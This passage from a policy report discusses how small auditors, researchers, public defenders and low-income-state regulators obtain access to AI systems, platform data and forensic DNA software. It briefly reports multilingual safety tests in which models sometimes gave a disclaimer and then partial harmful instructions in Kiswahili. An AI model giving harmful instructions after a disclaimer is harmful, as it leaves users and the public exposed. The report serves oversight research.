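The fourth function deals with the conflict of interest most directly. An auditor whose next job depends on the clearinghouse gains nothing by pleasing the developer, and a developer cannot shop around for a lenient firm. A small auditor would also no longer need a sales team or contacts at the developer.

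Good evidence for this mechanism comes from another field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of the readings checked again. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. AI audits may also be harder to check than pollution readings, which a second team can repeat, because experts may disagree about whether an AI safeguard is good enough.

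The fees could help small overseers cover the cost of entry. Suppose six developers each paid $5 million a year, another invented figure. The $30 million fund would pay for 90 audits at $300,000 each and leave $3 million to help new auditors qualify. That would be enough for seven small groups to meet the conditions in the earlier example, at $400,000 per group. Without such support, a clearinghouse with strict standards could assign work to the same few large firms.

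The main weakness is that membership is voluntary. A developer with something to hide could stay out, and each member that left would remove a sixth of the funding. Congress or the states could make membership a condition of selling AI to the government, much as Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits. That would cover most of the largest developers, but not a company that didn't want government contracts.

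The Federation proposes private auditors under federal oversight partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The clearinghouse would be exposed to the same political pressure. An administration that distrusted effective altruists could refuse to accredit METR, and one that was close to a developer could assign it a friendly auditor. Published criteria, random assignment among qualified auditors and a right of appeal would make both harder.

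Assignment also does not give an auditor more access to the model or the right to publish. If developers could still limit what auditors see and edit their reports, choosing auditors neutrally would make little difference to what the public learns. Developers could accept minimum terms on access and publication when they join the clearinghouse, so that a small auditor would not have to negotiate them alone with a company many times its size.

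## Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union gives outsiders a legal right to data, which an audit clearinghouse would not, though only for research on the largest online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with outside researchers who can keep it secure. According to *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026), no major industry had been under such a duty before.

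The law matters for AI oversight because platforms use recommender systems, which are AI systems that choose and order what each user sees. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that showing someone particular content may count as an automated decision about that person, notably if it can have serious consequences. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that the chatbot ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine under the law. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, and its voluntary programme will then no longer be the only route to its data.

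Platforms had been closing researchers' older routes to data. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access in 2023, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Public and non-public data

Article 40 sets different conditions for access to public and non-public data. The table is based on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the Commission's research service.

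| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts that anyone can see on the platform | What users saw in their feeds, tests of new features, moderation records |
| Who decides on the application | The platform | A national authority |
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Not required | Required |
| Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, proof of data security | Required | Required |
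| Free publication of results | Not required | Required |

Under both routes, the data must be necessary for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. Researchers can be anywhere in the world.

Non-profits can get public data without any special status, and some can also get non-public data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Article 40 DSA* that a "research organisation" may include a civil society group that does scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission. Journalists and independent researchers who aren't affiliated with a research organisation can get only public data.

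### From researcher to coordinator to platform

An application for non-public data goes through five steps.

1. The researcher files an application on the Commission's online portal, with evidence on every condition. A study of three platforms needs three applications.
2. A Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises the DSA in each member state, assesses it. Researchers may apply to the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most of the large platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán.
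3. Within 80 working days, the deciding coordinator either sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and the means of access, or tells the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It can also propose mediation. A platform that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may have to appeal under Irish law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.
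5. The researcher receives the data through a transfer or works on it in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which the researcher cannot copy the data.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application failed at the third step. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

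The application failed on five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved its status as researchers, its independence from commercial interests or its data security. It also had not justified the data and time frames it asked for, or explained how it would protect personal data when publishing. All three members worked full time at universities, but their proof of researcher status failed because the documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority, Coimisiún na Meán, which accepts only English and Irish, as it says in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

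The team's security plans met the standards that had won it research grants, and two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an applicant needs the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and that partners at different universities need contracts on who is liable for a leak. Few small NGOs employ lawyers, data protection officers or security staff. But the team also blamed itself for applying before the regulators had published much guidance, so later applicants may do better.

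Even after approval, a researcher must apply again to add a colleague, extend the access period or use the same data in another project. This is hardest on small groups that depend on doctoral students and staff on short contracts, because their members change often.

### The Irish survey of researchers

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, asked researchers about their plans between March and May 2025, before applications opened. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports 116 responses, 82% from universities and 12%, or about 14 people, from NGOs. The table shows how many respondents had each kind of support at their organisation.

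| Support available | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| IT specialists | 85% |
| Ethics committee | 85% |
| Data protection officer or similar | 79% |
| Legal or contract services | 74% |
| Data protection training | 63% |
| Secure processing environment | 39% |

Most respondents therefore had experts to consult but no secure environment, which the regulator may require for sensitive data. Many did not expect to need one. About a third planned to use a secure environment run by a third party, while 61% hoped to move the data to their organisation's own servers. Yet 53% expected to request individual-level data with names replaced by codes, which still counts as personal data under the GDPR, and 34% expected to request data that directly identifies people.

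They most often named secure funding as a barrier (58%), followed by the application process (47%) and compliance requirements (45%). Some 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms, and 33% lacked infrastructure or legal resources at their organisation. The law is partly responsible for the funding problem. Klinger and colleagues point out that applicants must document their funding before they can request data, while funders usually want confirmation of data access before they commit money.

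The regulator sent the survey through research networks and asked recipients to pass it on, so the respondents were self-selected. Their answers can show that a barrier exists and suggest what the regulator should explain better, but not how common the barrier is among all researchers. Well-connected researchers were more likely to receive the survey, and 72% of respondents had already worked with platform data, so the figures may overstate how ready the wider field is. People with bad experiences may also have been more likely to respond, which would make the results exaggerate the barriers. The report doesn't separate NGOs from universities, and 14 people would be too few for a reliable comparison.

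### Applications and decisions by September 2026

Researchers filed far fewer applications than survey respondents had expected. The 103 respondents who planned to apply within a year expected to file 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. After nearly seven months, coordinators had received only 49 from all researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Costs may have deterred some people, while others may have been waiting for guidance or have overestimated how many applications they would file.

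A Commission official told Brandstätter (2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*) that no researcher had obtained non-public data by 20 May 2026. On 16 September, the media scholar Axel Bruns took notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. His notes (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*) record that coordinators were questioning applicants over several rounds and had still approved nobody. The right had produced no data in almost eleven months, so it was of little practical use to large or small applicants.

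It is not known whether small applicants fare worse than large ones. The Commission's count covers the subjects of the applications, such as illegal content, advertising and AI features, but not refusals, waiting times or types of institution. The portal is meant to list only approved requests, so it will not show whose requests were refused. Coordinators could publish the missing figures at little cost and without naming anyone.

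The public-data route has given more researchers access, though acceptance rates vary by platform. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok's rate rose from 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's rose from 33% to 61%. Researchers who reported their own experiences waited an average of 69 days for X, 32 for TikTok and 13 for YouTube, but these averages come from only 17, 13 and 3 cases, respectively.

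### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first penalty under the DSA, fining X €120 million. Of that, €40 million concerned researchers' access to public data. The decision also covered misleading "blue checkmarks" and a poor advertising archive, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026).

Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, analysed a partly redacted copy of the decision that US lawmakers released. For the first five months of the duty, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled applications part time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but expected applicants to answer within two weeks.

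X also steered rejected applicants towards paid access. The data it offered researchers matched that of a subscription costing at least $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, which is more than half of a $100,000 research budget.

The Commission's rulings remove several of these obstacles for small overseers. Platforms must give eligible researchers public data for free, and cannot reject them for lacking an affiliation or for being outside the EU. X also cannot use its terms of service to forbid them from collecting public pages automatically (scraping). They may scrape without asking first, but X could still block their account or connection until they prove they are eligible. The academics who test AI models have no comparable legal protection from developers' terms.

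X had said it refused researchers outside the EU to protect data. The Commission answered that X was responsible for making data transfers to them comply with the GDPR. Marsh and Seiling expect platforms to cite applicants' security measures more often when refusing access, now that affiliation and location are harder to use as reasons. A platform that wants to avoid scrutiny can abuse a security condition more easily when it also judges whether applicants meet it, as it does for public data.

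The Commission announced on 16 July that it had approved X's plan for researcher access (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X is still contesting the decision in court, arguing, among other things, that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly (*Case T-120/26*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

### Cambridge Analytica and the case for conditions

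Platform data can reveal a person's politics, religion, health or sexuality. Even public posts by politicians may identify other people. Klinger and colleagues admit that researchers' storage practices were often "sloppy". Despite their refusal, Goanta and Iamnitchi write that as citizens they would be disappointed if Europe opened such data without strict safeguards.

In the best-known misuse of platform data, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz in 2014. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook at the time let apps collect data about users' friends too, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on US election campaigns. He had gathered it through his own company, using the access Facebook gave to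 app developers in general, so nobody had vetted him as a researcher.

The affair supports some of Article 40's conditions more than others. A check on commercial interests might have exposed Kogan's business with the consultancy, and a secure processing environment would have made it much harder to hand over a copy of the data. Requiring an affiliation would not have stopped him, because he had a university post. Affiliation does give the authorities an institution to hold responsible after a leak, which is a reason to require a responsible host for sensitive data, though the host need not be the researcher's employer.

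Platforms have an interest in exaggerating the danger of sharing data with researchers. According to Bruns's notes, platforms argued that researchers would handle data negligently, while the platforms themselves regularly sold the same data to paying customers.

### Shared facilities and tiered conditions

A shared secure environment could meet the security condition at a lower cost to each applicant. The DSA rules already allow a third party to run one. A national data archive or a group of universities could host many projects, and coordinators could approve its security once instead of examining new servers with every application. Small NGOs would need a right to use it on the same terms as universities, or the host would also be able to keep them out.

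Such a facility would also protect the data better than many small copies, because researchers could take away only their results, and staff would have to check that the results didn't identify anyone. The main added risk is that one break-in could expose the data of many projects, so the facility would need stronger security than a single university department does.

Lower security costs would solve only part of the problem. In the Dutch case, a shared facility would have dealt with the security failure and perhaps helped with the publication plan. The team would still have had to prove its status and independence and justify the data it wanted. Advice and standard documents would help more with those requirements. GESIS now advises applicants, and Marsh and Seiling mention model data-sharing agreements from the European Digital Media Observatory. In Britain, which is outside the DSA, an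 expert group has proposed steps towards a more secure framework for access, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026).

Tiered conditions would match the burden to the data. Coordinators already choose a means of access to suit the risk, and the Irish regulator regards anonymous, aggregated data as less risky than personal data. But every applicant for non-public data must still meet all seven criteria and go through the same procedure. A simpler system might have three tiers:

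- **Totals and averages**, such as how often a platform recommends a type of video: a short form, a declaration of funding and a standard agreement.
- **Individual records without names**: work inside an approved shared facility, with a full check on commercial interests.
- **Data that identifies people, or trade secrets**: the present procedure in full.

In the survey, 45% of respondents expected to ask for aggregated data, so the lightest tier could help many applicants. That tier would still need some safeguards, since an average for a very small group can reveal facts about its members. Coordinators could shorten the forms on their own, but the DSA sets the affiliation rule. Legislators would have to change the law to open even the lightest tier to independent researchers.

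A shared facility could also make it easier to check the results. Vetted researchers are not currently allowed to show the data to other researchers or to the reviewers of their papers, who must take the analysis on trust. If the rules allowed it, a reviewer could repeat the analysis inside the facility without receiving a copy of the data.

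## Public defenders facing DNA software and AI evidence

A public defender who cannot examine the prosecution's software may have to go to trial anyway, whereas researchers who fail to get a platform's data can apply again. Defenders read police reports, watch video, question witnesses, advise clients on plea offers and argue in court, usually with too little time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of 525 misdemeanour cases per defender in Utah and as many as 1,000 clients per defender in Louisiana. A defender who works 2,000 hours a year and has 1,000 clients can give each an average of two hours.

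The defence is often the only party in a case with a reason to test the state's software. Prosecutors want the court to accept their evidence, the vendor wants to keep selling the program, and the crime laboratory has usually relied on it in other cases. Judges mostly rule on the objections that lawyers bring them. If the defender lacks the time or money to object, probably no one will examine the program.

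### What DNA-mixture software computes

A crime laboratory copies short stretches of DNA at set places, called loci, and measures their lengths. Each person has at most two lengths at a locus, one from each parent, so an analyst can easily compare a clean sample from one person with a suspect's DNA. But a swab from a gun may hold DNA from three or four people. Their lengths overlap, some fail to register, stray DNA adds others, and the copying process creates false signals. Human analysts generally cannot work out which lengths in such a mixture came from which person.

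Two leading programs for this work are TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed by forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia.

1. An analyst enters the laboratory's chart, which shows each length as a peak, and usually an estimate of how many people contributed.
2. The program proposes a DNA profile for each contributor and an amount of DNA from each. It then calculates what peaks these would produce, allowing for missing and false signals.
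3. It compares the prediction with the real chart, changes the proposal slightly and tries again, tending to keep changes that improve the fit. STRmix accepts 100,000 steps as a warm-up before it starts collecting results.
4. Combinations of profiles that explain the chart well receive more weight.
5. The program compares the suspect's profile with the weighted combinations and reports a likelihood ratio (LR).

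LR = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the same results if an unrelated stranger contributed instead

The software's answer depends on which two explanations the analyst compares. *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (Geiger, 2022) describes a murder case in which New York City's own program analysed a DNA mixture from a kitchen sink. The result was 71.2 million times more probable if the mixture came from the victim and another person than if it came from two strangers. But it was 575 times more probable if that other person was a stranger than if he was the defendant.

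A high ratio is not the probability that the suspect is guilty, or even that the DNA is his. Keith Inman, a defence expert in another New Jersey case, said that with a ratio of 10,000, about 800 people in a population of eight million could match that well by chance.

### The vendors' terms for defence experts

STRmix and Cybergenetics both let the defence try their programs and, under stricter conditions, read the source code, the instructions programmers wrote. The table compares STRmix's published policy (2020) with Cybergenetics's, *Access to TrueAllele® Casework Software by Legal Teams* (2023).

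| | STRmix, April 2020 | TrueAllele, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial copy of the program | 60 days, for a $150 installation fee | 90 days, with no installation fee listed |
| Confidentiality agreement for source code | Company must receive it at least a month ahead | Same |
| Experts with a stake in competing software | Barred | Barred |
| Cost of disclosing the code | Recipient pays in full | Same |
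| Place of inspection | Company's lawyers' office in Akron, Ohio, under supervision | Company's lawyers' office in Pittsburgh, under supervision |
| Code covered | Only the version used in the case | Same |

STRmix's $150 fee is small even for a poor office, but it covers only the trial copy. The two policies are nearly identical on source code, and neither limits the costs the company may recover, so a defender cannot know the price before asking.

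The bar on competitors is reasonable because a rival could copy what it read. But it also excludes many of the people best able to find a mistake, since few experts understand this software as well as those who have built some. Access is also limited to one version. A new version can require a new agreement and inspection, so defenders may have to pay the entry cost repeatedly.

### State v. Pickett

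The best-documented fight over these terms began with an April 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask but could not interpret the samples from the guns. TrueAllele then linked him to one gun but did not link the other man to any sample.

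Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the co-founder of Cybergenetics. The company offered an inspection on these terms:

- Only an expert could attend, at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and constant video recording.
- The expert could take notes only by hand and had to give them to the company afterwards.
- The expert could have no commercial, research or employment interest in competing software.
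- Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty.

The prosecution later dropped some conditions, including the surrender of notes and large inspection fees, and offered to hold the inspection at its own office. It kept the rule on handwritten notes and still insisted on the $1 million liability, even for negligence, and on $3 million of insurance cover. Nathan Adams, the defence's software expert, objected that he could not test the program properly without running the code. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

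TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all, or 17,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed rate of $250 an hour, that would cost $4.25 million. Perlin gave the estimate as a reason not to read the code at all, but the judges took it as proof that looking at the code under supervision, with a pen, was not a meaningful review.

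In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, decided in February 2021, the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court ordered disclosure of the DNA software's code and the records of its development and testing. It held that defendants can get such material for a hearing on the reliability of new DNA software if they show a particular need for it. A judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case.

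The court did not dispute that the code was a trade secret, and proposed protecting it with a court order under which anyone who leaked it could be punished for contempt. The judges pointed to a model order for patent lawsuits in northern California, which lets experts print parts of the code and imposes no automatic financial liability. If such an order protects technology companies from direct competitors, it should be enough for an expert working for a public defender. Because the penalty applies only after a proven violation, a careful expert would pay nothing, whereas the insurance requirement makes every expert buy coverage.

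### What reviewers found in New York's program

The court's strongest example was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which had produced the kitchen-sink results. New York City's medical examiner developed it and used it in thousands of criminal cases. After a federal judge gave the defence access to the code, Adams found that the program did not follow the method its developers had described in their validation studies.

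FST removed loci from the calculation, without any notice to the user, when a sum of frequencies exceeded 0.97. Neither the publications about FST nor its validation records mentioned this, and there were signs that programmers had added the function after a validation study. According to the Appellate Division, the program overestimated the likelihood of guilt as a result. The medical examiner's office stopped using FST.

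John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, and his colleagues called the function "minor and largely innocuous". They said they had rediscovered it by testing FST and then confirmed it in the code, Forensic Magazine reports in *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. They may be right about its effect on most results. But access to the code revealed that laboratories and courts had relied on an incorrect description of the program.

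In 2022 a New Jersey court overturned the murder conviction in the kitchen-sink case. Geiger wrote that neither FST nor the city's method for testing tiny amounts of DNA was generally accepted among scientists. The decision concerned the science as a whole, so the hidden function alone does not explain it.

### Are validation studies enough?

Vendors reply that the way to check a program is to run it. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the software identifies them and rejects everyone else. "Lawyers read, scientists test," Perlin told Forensic Magazine. Both access policies also state that testing is better than reading the source code.

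This is a good argument about common errors. If a program regularly implicated the wrong people, tests on thousands of known mixtures should reveal it. Tests are less convincing about rare faults, because a program can handle every test sample correctly and still fail on an unusual one. They also cannot confirm the exact size of a likelihood ratio. An examiner can check a breathalyser reading against a blood test, but has no separate measurement of the true ratio.

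The judges in Pickett also doubted that the validation studies of TrueAllele were independent. Seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written or co-written six of those and advised on the other. None of the studies checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

Most courts have nevertheless accepted the vendor's argument. A Pennsylvania court accepted it in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), relying on two studies Perlin had co-written. Later courts cited that decision without investigating further, and the judges in *Pickett* called the result a "house of cards". By then eighteen courts had refused requests for an independent review of the code.

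Five years after the Pickett ruling, courts were still refusing access to the code, and defendants in most states could not count on seeing it. Cybergenetics' own list of rulings, *TrueAllele® Source Code*, covers 24 cases. Courts refused access in 14 and ordered it in two, Pickett's and one in Virginia. In the other eight, judges dealt with the source code when deciding whether to admit the evidence. The latest refusal came from a Georgia court on 12 February 2026, after experts had testified.

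Part of the case against STRmix in Pickett has also weakened. The court wrote that an independent code review had uncovered false results in 60 cases, although it acknowledged elsewhere that testing had found STRmix's errors first. Within two weeks, *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett* (STRmix, 2021) objected that several briefs had misdescribed the software. A trial judge later found that one of those briefs had made inaccurate claims about recalculated results. The FST example supports code review much better than the STRmix one does.

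### What three days with the code produced

Lemieux (2025) was the trial judge in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a case about the killing of a family of four. The defence got the access that Pickett's lawyers had fought for, but could not show that STRmix was unreliable.

Adams inspected the code of one version from 1 to 3 November 2022. He could not build a working copy to run because he lacked a licence file. He said he had told the vendor's lawyers about his difficulties, but the judge found that he had not asked for help. A second expert, Paul Martin, had similar trouble with a newer version, but he contacted the vendor and got it solved. Martin thought the code was professional and well written, although he believed the older version had not been tested enough. He had examined only parts of the code in detail because that was all the defence had hired him to do.

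The judge criticised the defence's software experts for calling a full review essential when none of them had completed one. After twelve days of testimony and argument, he ruled that STRmix was reliable and admitted the evidence, three years after the defence first challenged it.

Access to the code therefore helps a defender little without time, a working copy and money for experts. Hiring one expert for three eight-hour days would cost $6,000 at the assumed rate of $250 an hour, before travel, a report and testimony. The Caneiro defence called five experts, and the prosecution called seven. According to Cheong and colleagues, New Jersey has a relatively well-resourced public defender system, so a small county office elsewhere would struggle to call as many experts.

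Confidentiality rules also prevent defenders from sharing what they learn. Adams had reviewed STRmix for earlier cases and suggested that he had seen serious flaws, but said old agreements stopped him from describing them. The judge could not give weight to flaws he could not examine. The next defender therefore has to pay to find any real flaws again, and the vendor has to keep answering the same suspicion even if there are none.

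One independent review of each major version, with published findings, would be cheaper for everyone. New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered something similar for a breathalyser in *State v. Chun* (2008), and outside reviewers found significant errors in its code. A vendor would also show its code to fewer people, which reduces the risk of a leak. Defenders would still need an expert to check how the laboratory used the program on their client's sample, but not to examine the whole program.

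Defendants can benefit from reliable software too. In August 2025 prosecutors in Massachusetts dropped the case against Edward Wright, who had spent 41 years in prison for murder. Cybergenetics' *Wright exoneration* (2025) describes how TrueAllele found evidence in his favour on a washcloth, in work with the New England Innocence Project. A rule that kept all such programs out of court would also keep out evidence that could help innocent people.

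### The Princeton interviews

Defenders might also use AI to review evidence they have no time to read or watch. Cheong and colleagues at Princeton University interviewed 14 practitioners between March and August 2025 to learn whether they used it this way. Thirteen were current or former defenders, including court-appointed private lawyers, and one was an investigator.

The researchers held 12 interviews by video, two of them with a pair of participants. They presented realistic cases, such as a traffic stop that led to a drug charge, and asked how the participants would handle them. They also asked open-ended questions about AI and daily work. At least two researchers then sorted each transcript by theme.

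Ten of the 14, or 71%, said they had not used AI professionally. The researchers identified four barriers:

- **Cost.** A defender in a county office needed approval for every purchase. A private lawyer who took court appointments could not afford Westlaw, a standard legal database, let alone an AI service.
- **Office rules.** Some offices allowed only approved commercial systems, while others gave no more than general warnings.
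- **Confidentiality.** All participants named this as their main concern. They would not enter details that identified a client into a system without formal clearance.
- **Quality.** Eight found the tools unhelpful or unreliable. One said that legal research products cited real cases that did not support the point in question.

Twelve participants were eager to use AI on evidence, mainly to transcribe and summarise recordings. One described a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Another said that prosecutors had automated summaries of police video that defenders could not afford. Participants wanted humans to handle courtroom argument, strategy and most contact with clients.

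The sample is too small and uneven to show how many defenders use AI. Five participants came from one federal office, where the researchers had presented the project at a staff meeting. Six were law professors who had left defence work, and only one of them reported professional use, compared with three of the eight participants still practising. The split between users and non-users is also imprecise, since one of the ten non-users, a professor, described using ChatGPT to find articles on a topic they were working on. The four barriers are better supported than the percentage of users, because participants in different kinds of practice described them in detail.

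### Closed systems and local models

Lawyers must keep client information confidential, so the cheapest AI tools are the riskiest for them to use. A public chatbot sends what the user types to another company, which may store it or use it for training. That text could include a client's medical history or an admission made in private. Courts have not settled whether such records have the same legal protection as a lawyer's own notes, and a prosecutor might obtain them through a subpoena or search warrant.

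Large offices can buy a closed system, with a contract that limits data storage and keeps their data separate from other customers'. Many small offices cannot afford such systems, and the protection may be incomplete. Cheong and colleagues warn that a legal product may pass data to a model run by a different company, and that offices have no public test for checking a vendor's promises.

The researchers prefer open models that run on an office's own computers, so that evidence never leaves the building. They note that some of these models can run on ordinary laptops and that transcription, sorting and summaries do not need the most advanced AI. Open-weight models are a cheap option for defenders, but developers cannot recall them if someone else misuses them.

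At an invented price of $200 a month per lawyer, a closed system would cost an office of five $12,000 a year, while a computer that can run a model might cost $4,000 once. But someone has to install the model, secure the computer and check the results, and a small office may have no technical staff. The researchers suggest that states pool this support. A shared team could prepare one tested system for many offices, and each office would keep its own files.

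Even a local model would not satisfy every condition prosecutors set. Two participants said that prosecutors handed over some sensitive records, such as warrants naming informants, only if the defence agreed not to share them outside the office or submit them to AI. The ban on sharing protects informants whatever software the defence uses, and also banning AI adds little when the computer has no outside connection, yet it prevents even simple transcription. Prosecutors could allow offline tools and keep the rest of the agreement.

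Human checking adds to the cost. A lawyer can verify the citations in a motion in about two hours, but making sure that AI missed nothing in 200 hours of video would require someone to watch all of it. Defenders can check the passages a tool finds against the original recording, but it is much harder to catch a passage the tool misses, even though that passage may be the one that helps the client.

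### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In both Pickett and Caneiro, an expert who had helped develop the software testified, so the defence had someone to question. A party might instead offer a program's output without an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert in a US federal court must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on enough data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Because a program's output is not a witness's testimony, it might be admitted after an easier check that the process behind it produces accurate results.

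In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence coming from a witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

Defence lawyers feared that a rule for admitting software output without an expert would encourage prosecutors not to call one. A prosecutor could give the judge the vendor's validation studies, win a ruling that the program was reliable, and then show the jury its result. The defence would have no expert to cross-examine about why an analyst had assumed three contributors instead of four, or whether the program had ever failed on a similar sample. The constitutional right to confront witnesses might not help, because courts have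 often held that a machine's output is not a human statement.

The committee said in its draft note that it did not intend the rule to encourage parties to replace live experts. Supporters could also argue that a strict reliability test is better than the weaker check that would otherwise apply. But the TrueAllele rulings show how readily courts accept a vendor's studies as proof of reliability, which makes the defence lawyers' fear reasonable. A rule that also required prosecutors to produce a qualified witness would keep the stricter test and preserve cross-examination.

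The proposed test would also apply to the defence. Suppose a defender used AI to clarify a muffled recording and wanted to play the result for the jury. If no expert testified, the defender would have to prove that the tool was reliable, perhaps with data that only its vendor held. A prosecutor could often call an analyst from a state laboratory, while the defender would have to find money for an outside expert. The defender would not face this burden if they used AI only to find a passage and then played the original recording.

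In June 2026 the proposal went back for further study, leaving federal courts without a special rule for such evidence. Most public defenders work in state courts, but many states model their rules of evidence on the federal ones.

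## Regulators in small and low-income states

A state regulator has powers that a public defender lacks, but a small state may not have the staff, computers or model access to use them. For example, the international network of AI safety institutes, whose only African member is Kenya, tested AI agents in July 2025. Kenyan staff wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and the published reports do not mention Kenya running any models.

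Kenya had played a smaller part in an exercise that February, when its staff marked and analysed Kiswahili answers that Singapore had collected from two models. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, and a model sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions. A regulator would want to repeat the test whenever the models changed, but the reports give Kenya no right to do so.

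### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Adan and colleagues developed a framework with four dimensions to describe arrangements like these. The table applies it to Kenya's role in the July test.

| Dimension | Question | Kenya's position |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computers, data, money and models? | Wrote tasks, but did not set the scoring or run the models |
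| Access | On what terms can the evaluator use these resources, and for how long? | Worked through the lead institute, with no published terms for renewal |
| Adequacy | Is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place it is supposed to inform? | Added regional risks, but automated scoring was among the least reliable in Kiswahili |
| Independence | Can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and carry on without anyone's approval? | Staff received credit as co-authors, but had no documented right to rerun the test |

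Power has two parts. Design authority is control over the content and rules of a test, and infrastructure authority is control over the resources needed to run it. An evaluator can have one without the other, which gives four possible arrangements:

- **Extractive collaboration:** the evaluator contributes data, labour or some tasks to a test that others control.
- **Dependent innovation:** the evaluator designs the test but needs other people's resources to run or continue it.
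- **Constrained independence:** the evaluator designs the test and controls at least some of the resources, but has too few to expand or keep going.
- **Execution without design:** the evaluator runs a test that others designed.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to cover at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers each coded every project independently, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

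Four projects were classed as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. African evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. Two projects reached a high level of independence, and in both the African team controlled the design and the resources. One was a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda. The other was SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in southern African languages. South African universities built it with their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

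The researchers acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly circular because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The more informative result is that expertise and design work did not make up for a lack of resources.

More computing power would not have solved every problem. In one project, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but all the analysis took place in Spain. The analysis needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so the hospitals' lack of control had little to do with the price of hardware.

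### Why a grant counts as the evaluator's own

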